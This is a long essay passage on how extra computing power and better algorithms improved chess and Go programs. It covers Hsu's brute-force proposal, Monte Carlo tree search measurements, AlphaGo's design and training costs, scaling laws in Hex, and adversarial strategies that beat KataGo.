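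A Go program could accept a probable answer instead of a proof, and Boesch suggested that 100 random playouts might sometimes be enough. But Hsu guessed that Monte Carlo methods, which use such playouts, would play no significant role in beating the best players on the full board. He wrote this in a sidebar to his article, and a contributor to Shriver's thread quoted it.

### Would 12 plies have been enough?

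Hsu's prediction also required his machine to win with a 12-ply search. He assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players, so a machine that searched as deeply as Deep Blue and evaluated positions properly should match its results. The New York Times had dismissed even a 14-ply search because the program couldn't score the final positions, but Hsu's evaluation would work out the result of fights still undecided after 12 plies. Long forced sequences, which Go players often read far beyond 12 plies, would therefore be less of a problem than the search depth suggests.

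Quiet positions with a lot of open space are harder to evaluate. Benjamin Teuber complained on the mailing list that Hsu had ignored the difficulty of determining which groups live and of turning that information into an evaluation function. Caching addresses only the first problem. Early in the game, most of the board belongs to nobody, so even a program that knows the status of every group has to judge how much territory each player is likely to get. Deep Blue had thousands of positional factors to help with the equivalent problem in chess, and Hsu did not say what would replace them in Go.

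If professionals could outplay a 12-ply machine, the time needed to search further would depend on null-move pruning. Ideal null-move pruning leaves 200⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹¹, final positions after 20 plies. If each evaluation takes as much computation as searching 1,000 positions, Hsu's machine could search them in about three seconds. If each takes as much as a million, the search would take just under an hour. With alpha-beta pruning alone, it would take more than 32,000 years per move, even with the faster evaluation.

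Hsu planned to have graduate students at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, design a preliminary machine, and to follow it with a full-scale project if their results supported his ideas. It is unclear how far they got. Boesch pointed to a rough precedent, a chess-style Go program by the chess programmer Chrilly Donninger and the Go programmer Peter Woitke. He estimated that it was about 600 Elo weaker than the best programs on the 9-by-9 board, based on Donninger's report that it won 60 percent of its games against the free program GNU Go. This suggests that chess methods alone did not transfer well, but it is weak evidence against a plan that relied on much faster hardware. If each doubling of speed added 100 Elo, a machine 64 times as fast would make up 600 Elo against an opponent whose hardware stayed the same.

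AlphaGo's victory in 2016 came within Hsu's ten years, but AlphaGo won by other means, so it did not test his design. Brute-force Go would need vastly more hardware than anyone could build if the search worked out every position afresh. It is unproven whether this is also true of a search that reuses its results. Such a search could take anywhere from a fraction of a second to longer than the age of the universe per move, depending mainly on how often a fight in one part of the board changes the outcome of another.

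## What did measurements of chess and Go programs find?

Hsu's case rested on arithmetic. A more direct test, for programs that people actually ran, is to have a program play a copy of itself or a fixed opponent and change only the computing power it gets for each move.

### Chess: what one more ply is worth

In the 1970s Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 study) ran this test on his chess machine Belle, matching versions that differed only in search depth. According to Grace, who draws on Levy and Newborn's account, each extra ply added about 200 Elo between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Above a rating of 2,000 and a depth of seven plies, each extra ply added less. Newborn found a similar slowdown when he tested greater depths. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000, so the gains began to shrink near the limit of what computers could then do.

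Searching one ply deeper in chess takes a sixfold increase in speed, or 2.6 doublings, so Belle's gain of 200 Elo per ply works out to about 77 Elo per doubling. Because Belle searched every legal move to a set depth, its matches are close to a pure measurement of brute force. In Go, an extra ply takes 14 times the computing power even with ideal pruning, so the same gain per ply would be only 52 Elo per doubling.

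Levy and Newborn also looked for the 200-point rule in the historical record. They found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace objects that this would mean eleven years of better software contributed almost nothing. The result also fits badly with Thompson's matches, which showed smaller gains above 2,000 points, because most of the best programs were already above that level.

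Ernst Heinz, Andreas Junghanns and others later ran similar experiments in several games. An extra ply usually made a program stronger, but the advantage shrank as both sides searched deeper.

Evidence from modern chess programs is messier. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a rating list, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace used another list to estimate that each doubling of the number of processors is worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. The extra cores and the 64-bit system would then add 90 to 150 points, which leaves between zero and 30 for the doubled speed. This subtraction is very rough, since the 150-point estimate exceeds the total gain. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling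 the number of processors.

Draws make it hard to interpret small gains at this level. A program that draws 80 percent of its games against a slower copy of itself and wins the rest never loses, yet its expected score is only 60 percent, a lead of 70 Elo. As play approaches perfection and draws become more common, rating differences must shrink, even if the faster program still finds better moves. Go has no draws, so its ratings don't have this problem, although perfect play would still set an upper limit.

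### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The main hardware tests in Go used programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges positions by playouts instead of an evaluation function. A single playout reveals very little, but the share of wins over thousands of playouts is a usable score. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe four steps that the program repeats until it runs out of time or memory:

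1. It starts from the current position and follows moves down the search tree until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on its path through the tree, and discards the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In their small example, the program plays Black and has finished four playouts, of which Black won two. Three playouts began with move A, and Black won two of them. The fourth began with move B, and Black lost.

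The program now has to decide where to spend its fifth playout. A has the better record, but a single loss is poor evidence against B. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give a standard rule for this decision. The program picks the move with the highest value of

wins / visits + √(2 ln N / visits)

where visits is the number of playouts that began with the move, and N is the number of playouts for all moves together. The second term is large for moves that have had few playouts. A's value is 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63, and B's is 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the program tries B again. If B loses a second time, its value falls to 1.27 while A's rises to 1.70, and the program returns to A.

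On White's turns the program counts White's wins instead, so the tree grows deepest along lines in which both players choose moves that have done well. At the end the program plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win percentage. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a move that has won 65,000 of 100,000 playouts is a safer choice than one that has won 7 of 10.

Strong programs make their playouts less random by favouring, for example, moves that capture stones or rescue them from capture, and moves that match small patterns around the last stone played. Many also use a shortcut called RAVE, which credits a move whenever the program plays it at any time during a winning playout. This gives the program a rough estimate of every move's value long before it has tested each one properly.

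### What doubling the playouts buys

Don Dailey's 2008 study tested two Go programs on the 9-by-9 board. MoGo was one of the best of its time, and FatMan was much weaker. At the lowest level, MoGo got 64 playouts and FatMan got 1,024, which made them about equally strong. Each higher level doubled the number of playouts, and so roughly doubled the computing power. The gain from each doubling diminished at higher levels. The study is one of those behind Grace's figure of around 100 Elo per doubling.

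Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, suspected that such ratings were distorted because programs had earned them largely against versions of themselves. To check, Dailey had MoGo play up to 500 games at each level against GNU Go alone. *Is Rémi correct?* (McIntyre 2008) reported the results. The table shows every second level, with GNU Go's rating fixed at 1,800 in both cases.

| MoGo's computing power | Rating in the main study | Gain per doubling | Rating against GNU Go only | Gain per doubling |
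|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1,093 | | 1,281 | |
| 4 times | 1,554 | 231 | 1,711 | 215 |
| 16 times | 1,971 | 209 | 1,961 | 125 |
| 64 times | 2,270 | 150 | 2,124 | 82 |
| 256 times | 2,470 | 100 | 2,319 | 98 |

Coulom was right. Over these eight doublings MoGo gained 1,377 points in the main study but only 1,038 against GNU Go. Dailey had expected some distortion but was surprised by how much there was. The gains against GNU Go fall early and then appear to level off, but the last figures are uncertain because MoGo was winning 95 percent of its games by then, and a few extra wins or losses could move its rating by tens of points.

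Bourki and colleagues, who worked on MoGo, tested much larger numbers of playouts and included the full-size board. They matched a version with twice as many playouts against one with the basic number. The Elo figures in this table come from applying the rating formula to their results.

| Playouts of the weaker version | Stronger version's wins, 9 by 9 | Elo gain | Stronger version's wins, 19 by 19 | Elo gain |
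|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, doubling the number of playouts helps a program a lot when it has few and much less when it has many. Anyone who had tested only the first few thousand playouts would have badly overestimated how much a supercomputer would help. Bourki and colleagues note that published experiments usually did stop at small numbers, because long games take a lot of computing time. They found the same decline in Havannah, another board game. There, a program using the slower, better kind of playout won 63 percent of games with 100 playouts against 50, but only 52 percent with 10,000 against 5,000.

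The most careful test on the full board used an opponent of a different design. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, increased their program's playouts from 15,625 to 8 million per move, nine doublings, and kept the opponent, Fuego, at 550,000. Pachi took about as much time with 250,000 playouts as Fuego did with 550,000. Around that point, each doubling added about 100 Elo. By the top of the range, the gain per doubling had dropped to about 50, but there was no sign that further doublings would stop helping. Testing further was impractical because each measurement took 5,000 games, and a game at 8 million playouts lasted more than nine hours.

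Baudiš and Gailly also compared self-play with games against a different program. Going from one processor core to two gained Pachi 380 Elo against its own slower version but only 150 against Fuego. They called self-play figures rather misleading and urged other teams to test against different programs. Self-play probably inflates the gain because two copies of a program share the same weaknesses. The faster copy finds nearly every good move the slower one finds and a few more, so it wins reliably, whereas a different program can exploit mistakes that neither copy detects.

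In a forum thread called *Go questions*, Coulom guessed that returns to computing power diminish even faster against people than against computers. The closest thing to a measurement is Pachi's ranks on an internet Go server. Pachi held a rank of 1 dan, a solid amateur level, on one machine with eight threads, and reached 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. It gained two ranks from 176 times as many threads, or about seven and a half doublings. Some of the extra power was wasted because the machines had to exchange results over an ordinary network, so the comparison understates what Pachi would have gained from 176 times as much time on a single machine.

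### Why more playouts don't always help

Go programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had weaknesses that extra computing power did little to fix. Bourki and colleagues studied the semeai, a race in which each of two neighbouring groups can survive only by capturing the other. The group with more liberties normally wins, and even a beginner can count liberties.

MoGo was tested on two positions with capturing races. In the first, Black has to play in the race at once, and with 1,000 playouts MoGo found a good move only 32 percent of the time. In the second, Black is two liberties ahead and should play elsewhere. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 playouts but only 58 percent of the time with 30,000, which take thirty times as much computing power.

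The problem is that the simulated players in playouts move half-randomly and don't count liberties, so they often lose races they should win. If this skews the win rate for a position, running more playouts gives a more precise estimate of the skewed rate but doesn't remove the skew. The tree search can correct this only by following the race move by move to its end, and each possible move elsewhere on the board along the way adds another branch to check.

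Adding knowledge about these races had limited benefit. Bourki and colleagues built a solver for them and used it to give good moves extra credit and to discard playouts that contradicted its result. Together these changes raised MoGo's success in the first position to 84 percent, but in the second position the version with both changes chose correctly only 54 percent of the time with 30,000 playouts. None of the versions they tried beat ordinary MoGo in full games.

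A later study, *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree*, tested ten leading programs on positions with two safe groups and on cases of seki, in which opposing groups coexist because neither side can attack without losing its own stones. A few of the best programs could handle most of these positions because their playouts already resolved them correctly. Programs whose playouts resolved them incorrectly had difficulty correcting the error by searching.

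When Baudiš and Gailly removed the small-pattern rule from Pachi's playouts, the program lost about 450 Elo with 20,000 playouts a move and about 500 with 250,000. Without the rule about captures, it lost 700 and 949 Elo respectively. At 100 Elo per doubling of hardware, the pattern rule alone added as much strength as about five doublings. Neither rule became less valuable on faster hardware.

### Do the gains run out?

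Some researchers concluded that their programs were close to their maximum strength. Richard Segal, who had studied whether a supercomputer could improve Fuego, played 1,000 full-board games at each of several time limits, giving one copy of the program twice as much time as the other. The gain from doubling kept falling, and the curve he fitted to the results flattened out well below expert play. He estimated that Fuego was already within 500 Elo of that limit on the 32-core machine it used in competitions.

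In Segal's simulations, Monte Carlo tree search could share its work almost perfectly among at least 64 threads. Using thousands of threads in a normal game was pointless, however, because the program would reach the limit of its strength. Baudiš and Gailly found similarly efficient sharing in their tests. On 22 cores, Pachi played as well as it would on one core with 21.7 times as much time.

When Segal described his results on the computer-go mailing list in 2011, Nick Wedd objected that gains can keep getting smaller without adding up to a finite total. If strength grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, each doubling adds less than the last, but strength still has no ceiling. Segal acknowledged that his data might not be enough to distinguish a ceiling from an extremely slow rise.

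He also believed he could prove that a well-designed program of this type eventually plays perfectly, though it could take an absurdly long time. If a move looks good for a million playouts before the program finds the reply that refutes it, the program may need millions more to lower the move's average and switch to another. Dailey rejected the idea of a ceiling altogether. He thought the only way to demonstrate one was to run thousands of games at about a day per move, and nobody had done that.

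In practice, the two sides were closer than they sounded. On the kind of curve Wedd had in mind, the first doubling of computing power might add 100 Elo, the second 50, the third 33, and so on. A gain of 900 Elo would then take 4,550 doublings. The curve never flattens completely, but nobody could buy that much computing power.

### How much of the historical progress came from hardware?

Grace also compared these tests with decades of records. The best chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and the best Go programs by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. She concluded that roughly half of the progress in each game may have come from hardware.

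The tests are consistent with that estimate but do not establish it precisely. If computing power doubles every two years and each doubling adds 50 Elo, faster hardware accounts for 25 of the 50 points that chess programs gained each year. At Belle's rate of 77 Elo per doubling, it accounts for nearly 39. In Go, Baudiš and Gailly found that one handicap stone was worth about 70 Elo against Fuego. At that value, gaining 100 Elo every two years from doubled computing power would equal about 0.7 stones a year. Baudiš and Gailly expected a stone to be worth more between equal versions of the same program, which would lower the figure.

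Grace warned that the data were very noisy. The Swedish chess list introduced a much better program, Rybka 3, at about the same time as its new computers, so the ratings alone can't separate their effects. On another chess list, the top programs all lost about 200 points at once in 2012, presumably because the organisers changed their method. The Go records are worse, because older programs rarely played in human tournaments and later ones often used faster machines for important events. In one series of challenge matches against young players, the handicap that the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years.

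Some individual comparisons clearly show that software mattered a great deal. At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, the Go program Zen, running on a single four-core machine, defeated Fuego on 80 cores and MoGo on 640. In chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* calculates that Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, earned a rating of 3,302 on an old home computer while examining about 17.5 million positions per move, a number Deep Blue examined in less than a tenth of a second.

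### An illustrative extrapolation

The measured declines make a large difference to any forecast based on hardware. Take a program that trails the best human players by 900 Elo, and suppose that its first doubling of computing power adds 100. If every later doubling also adds 100, the program needs nine doublings, or 512 times the computing power. If each doubling instead adds 10 percent less than the one before, the total after n doublings is

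100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total passes 900 at the 22nd doubling, when the program has about 4 million times its original computing power. It never reaches 1,000, so no amount of hardware would close a gap of 1,000.

These numbers are illustrative, but a decline of 10 percent per doubling is realistic. Pachi's gain halved over roughly five doublings, or about 13 percent per doubling. In MoGo's self-play matches, the gain fell by about 8 percent per doubling on the small board and 21 percent on the full one. As the table shows, a difference of a few percentage points in this rate changes the answer considerably.

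| Gap to close | No decline | 8% less each time | 10% less each time | 13% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Elo | 5 doublings | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 900 Elo | 9 | 16 | 22 | never |
| 1,100 Elo | 11 | 26 | never | never |

The rate of decline hardly matters for a gap of 500 Elo. If computing power doubles every two years, a gap of 900 would close in 18 years with no decline, in 44 years with a 10 percent decline, and never with a 13 percent decline. No experiment of the time was precise enough to distinguish a 10 percent decline from a 13 percent one. The real gap was in the range where this difference matters most. Coulom wrote in *Go questions* that the best programs still needed about five handicap stones against professionals, which he put at more than 1,000 Elo.

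The calculation assumes that the program itself never changes. It also describes selective programs that learn about a position from playouts, so it is weak evidence about a brute-force machine like Hsu's.

Later Go programs, which used neural networks to judge positions, gained much more from extra computing power than Pachi and MoGo, whose gains had fallen to 50 or 60 Elo per doubling. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played two copies of a new version of Crazy Stone against each other, giving one twice as much time per move. The gain was 168 Elo on a phone and 147 on a PC about ten times as fast. Each test had only 80 games, so either figure could be off by about 90 points. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, reports a gain of about 200 Elo from doubling the simulations per move, even for the final, strongest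 version of the program.

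## How did machines beat the best Go players without brute force?

In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Like Pachi and MoGo, it used Monte Carlo tree search, but neural networks suggested which moves to search and scored the positions that the search reached.

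A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable values. Training changes those values a little at a time until the formula gives good answers on a large set of examples. Programmers therefore didn't have to supply Go judgement rule by rule, which the pessimists had thought would be necessary.

### Learning to choose moves and score positions

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo was trained. The researchers first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, to predict the moves of strong players in 160,000 games from an internet Go server. It picked the player's actual move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. They also trained a much simpler predictor for playouts. It was right only 24 percent of the time but chose a move 1,500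 times faster.

They then had the policy network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it played in a game more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, even though Pachi ran 100,000 playouts per move and the network didn't look ahead.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. At first the team trained it on complete human games, and it largely memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so a few hundred positions from one game are little more useful for training than a single position. The team solved this by having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. A single evaluation by the resulting value network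 was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Go programmers finally had a fast evaluation function, and it estimated the chance of winning instead of the score, as Müller had recommended.

### How the networks guide the search

At each position in its tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

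where P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Suppose that c is 1 and the favourite move has an average result of 0.05. Another move has a probability of 0.001, and the search has never tried it, so its average result counts as 0. After 100 simulations its bonus is 0.001 × √100, or 0.01, and the program doesn't try it. After 10,000 simulations its bonus is 0.1, and the program tries it. Under the standard rule that Bourki and colleagues gave, an untried move has an infinite bonus, so the program has to try all 200 or so legal moves before it can concentrate on any of them.

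When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The policy network reduces the number of moves the program has to consider, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look.

Silver and colleagues tested what each component contributed by removing the others. Every version had five seconds per move on the same machine.

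| Components | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |

On the same scale, the best commercial program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. The policy network alone won 78 percent of its games against the version that searched using only playouts. Scoring positions with both the value network and playouts worked much better than using either one, probably because they make different mistakes.

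Better judgement helped only if it was fast enough. The team improved the policy network's predictions by enlarging it and averaging its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Playing without search, this version beat the standard network in 69 percent of games. But it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, and the full program using it won only 5 percent of games against the standard AlphaGo.

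### What more hardware added

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on different hardware, at two seconds per move. The main constraint was the number of GPUs, graphics chips that evaluate neural networks quickly. The last column of the table shows the average gain in Elo per doubling of GPUs from the row above.

| Setup | GPUs | Search threads | Elo | Elo per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
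| One machine | 1 | 40 | 2,181 | |
| One machine | 2 | 40 | 2,738 | 557 |
| One machine | 4 | 40 | 2,850 | 112 |
| One machine | 8 | 40 | 2,890 | 40 |
| Many machines | 64 | 12 | 2,937 | 16 |
| Many machines | 112 | 24 | 3,079 | 176 |
| Many machines | 176 | 40 | 3,140 | 94 |
| Many machines | 280 | 64 | 3,168 | 42 |

The gain from 8 GPUs to 64 is unusually small, in part because the larger system ran only 12 search threads. Within each kind of setup, the gain per doubling falls steadily. The 176-GPU version that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs as the best single machine and was rated 250 Elo higher, a gain of 56 Elo per doubling. Pachi's gain had dropped to about 50 Elo per doubling by the end of its test, so AlphaGo's search had much the same diminishing returns, but AlphaGo had the advantage of starting about 1,600 Elo higher.

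Even 56 Elo per doubling may be too high, because these ratings come from versions of AlphaGo playing each other, and Baudiš and Gailly had found that such games exaggerate the benefit of hardware. In direct games, the 176-GPU version beat the single-machine version 77 percent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 210 Elo, or 47 per doubling.

Still, the extra hardware mattered for the match. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908, almost the same as the single-machine version's. Against the multi-machine version he played, his expected score was about 21 percent. He did win two of five informal games, which had shorter time limits.

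### What AlphaGo Zero changed

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network and dropped playouts. Their main innovation was to put the search inside the training process.

The network starts with random values, so it plays random moves. The program plays against itself, and before each move it runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. This search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to how often the search tried each move, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

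After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with the earlier versions at five seconds per move.

| Version | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
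| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, with no search | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

With no search at all, AlphaGo Zero's network was only 89 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds per move on 176 GPUs. That gap implies the network would win about 37 percent of games between them. AlphaGo Fan would have needed another 2,041 points to match AlphaGo Zero at full strength. At 56 points per doubling of computing power, that is 36 doublings, or roughly 90 billion times the computing power, even if the gain per doubling stopped shrinking.

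Search was still very valuable, adding 2,130 Elo to AlphaGo Zero's network. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so it could have run around 20,000 in five seconds. Going from a single evaluation to 20,000 takes a little over 14 doublings, so search added an average of about 150 Elo per doubling. The larger network may have been slower, which would make the average slightly higher.

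Chess shows a similar gap. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that learned from self-play in two and a half days on eight GPUs. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 96 Elo per doubling of searches.

### The cost of training

AlphaGo Zero needed little computing power during a game because DeepMind had already used an enormous amount to train it. The three-day training run produced 4.9 million games. If an average game lasted 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing them one after another would have taken about 12 years. At the same rate, the 29 million games of the 40-day run would have taken more than 70 years.

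Training the original AlphaGo's networks took 50 GPUs about 29 days: three weeks to imitate strong players, a day of self-play and a week for the value network. This is about 4 GPU-years, not counting the computation used to generate the value network's 30 million training games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives figures for later programs, including AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess.

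| Program | Training hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's networks | 50 GPUs for 29 days | 4 GPU-years |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

Go programs have run on different chips, but ELF OpenGo and Wu's program, KataGo, used the same model of GPU. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. If computing power doubled every two years, cheaper hardware alone would take 11 years to produce a saving that large.

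Wu improved training by having the network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, as well as who would win. A player can lose because of one badly judged corner, but the network can't locate that mistake from the win-or-loss result alone. It can locate the mistake from its errors in predicting ownership, so it needs fewer games to correct it. Wu also ran a quick search on three quarters of the moves and a full search on the rest. The quick searches allowed more games to be finished, which helped the network learn to predict winners, while the full searches supplied good moves to imitate.

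Wu tested the improvements by training versions of KataGo with one left out. Without the ownership and score predictions, KataGo took 1.65 times as long to reach a given strength, and with the same search length on every move it took 1.37 times as long. The six factors Wu measured multiply to about 9. Wu thought this understated their effect, since some of the improvements were still becoming more valuable when the short tests ended, and attributed some of the rest of the fiftyfold saving over ELF OpenGo to implementation. That saving therefore reflects inefficiencies in ELF OpenGo as well as new ideas in KataGo. The saving over Leela Zero, a volunteer project, was about tenfold.

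### Trading training for search

The cleanest measurements of how training and search substitute for each other come from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training.

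Playing strength barely rose at first, then climbed steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the steady climb, each tenfold increase in training compute added 500 Elo, or about 150 per doubling. These returns don't diminish when measured by the odds of winning, since each doubling more than doubles the odds against a fixed opponent.

Jones noticed that this is close to what happens in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's computing power wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggested that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, but treated the resemblance as a coincidence pending tests in other games.

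To measure how much search training could replace, Jones took networks trained on the 9-by-9 board and varied the size of their search during play from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, until the search could shrink no further. Suppose a program takes 1,000 units of computing to train and 15 units per game to run. Using 10,000 units for training would reduce the computing per game to 1 unit. The savings would make up for the extra 9,000 units after about 640 games, so heavy training makes sense for a program that will play many games.

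The trade between training and search works in proportions. In absolute terms, training takes far more computing power, because it has to improve the network's judgement across all the positions that might come up, while search only has to find a good move in one.

Even with learning, the training compute needed for perfect play grew exponentially with board size, increasing sevenfold with each extra row and column. On the 9-by-9 board, training to perfect play took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the same factor held up to 19 by 19, far beyond the sizes Jones tested, it would take around 100,000 years on that card.

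In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar laws for AlphaZero-type players they trained on Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength rose as a power of compute, with similar exponents in both games, and the best network size also rose as a power of compute. The power law for playing strength agrees with Jones's logarithmic result because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains.

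### Did AlphaGo win through hardware or algorithms?

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage compared the roles of AlphaGo's hardware and algorithms. The published ratings allow a rough version of that comparison, but the result depends heavily on the order of the calculation.

Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929, which was 1,211 points below AlphaGo with 176 GPUs. AlphaGo with a single GPU had a rating of 2,181. If we first switch from Crazy Stone to single-GPU AlphaGo and then add more GPUs, the algorithm accounts for 252 points of the gap and hardware accounts for the other 959. But 557 of those 959 points came from the second GPU, because a single GPU couldn't evaluate positions fast enough for AlphaGo's 40 search threads.

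We can also start by giving Crazy Stone more hardware. It ran on 32 ordinary processors, while the large AlphaGo system had 1,202 in addition to its GPUs. The difference is a little over five doublings, which would add roughly 260 to 520 Elo at the rate measured for Pachi, 50 to 100 Elo per doubling. The algorithm would then account for the remaining 690 to 950 points, more than half the gap. Neither order is correct, because the networks made the extra chips useful and the chips made the networks fast enough to use.

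Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, emphasized algorithms. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the Go methods of 2006 could not have matched AlphaGo with only modestly more computing power. The measurements support him, since even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, after nine more years of improvements, was 961 Elo points below AlphaGo running on a single machine. Closing that gap would have taken about 800 times the computing power if each doubling added 100 points, or 600,000 times if each added 50. If the gain per doubling had started at 100 points and shrunk as quickly as Pachi's did, no amount of hardware would have been enough.

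This argument compares old and new methods during play, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have used the new methods in 2006. If the price of computing halves every two years, AlphaGo's 4 GPU-years of training would have cost about 23 times as much in 2006 as in 2015, or the 2015 price of about 90 GPU-years. A large company might have paid for one such run, but probably not for the many trial networks needed to find a design that worked. University teams, which wrote many of the leading Go programs, couldn't have. On this view, cheaper hardware helped AlphaGo mostly by making it affordable to discover and train better algorithms.

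The causes of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero are clearer. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same set of games and gave them the same search and thinking time. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Part of the second gain came from faster evaluation, but none of that gain required more hardware. DeepMind (2017) also reported that successive versions used less power, at first because of better hardware and later because of better algorithms.

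### A weakness that more search did not remove

A program that plays well on average can still make serious errors. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against fixed versions of KataGo, first weak ones and then stronger ones. It learned a strategy in which KataGo's stones form a ring and KataGo fails to recognise that it is about to lose them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which uses the attack to test a new network design, reports that the attacker succeeds more than 77 percent of the time when KataGo searches 2,048 positions per move. Yet the attacker is weaker than human amateurs in ordinary games.

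Elo ratings can't represent this situation. Under Elo, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Here the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker. A program can therefore gain hundreds of points from extra computing power and still lose to an opponent with a very low rating.

Wang and colleagues found that their attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. That is about 12 doublings from 2,048. At 100 Elo per doubling, the extra search would be worth some 1,200 Elo against an ordinary opponent. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several other superhuman programs, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

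As with MoGo's mistakes in capturing races, the likely explanation is that the program scores the ring wrongly throughout the search tree unless it follows the fight almost to the capture. If the policy network gives the saving moves a low probability, the program runs few simulations of them and is less likely to follow the fight that far.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training games, which made the attacks harder but did not stop them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65 percent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer then added examples of that attack too. Another attacker, which used a larger ring, still won 56 percent against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move. Human players can easily handle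 all of these rings.

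## Why would returns diminish in tasks other than games?

Chess and Go programs usually had to multiply their computing power to gain each further step in strength. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam claimed much more broadly that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". Nobody can check "most" by counting, because there is no list of all tasks from which to draw a fair sample. But we can look for causes of diminishing returns that don't depend on games, and compare computing power with performance in fields that kept records of both.

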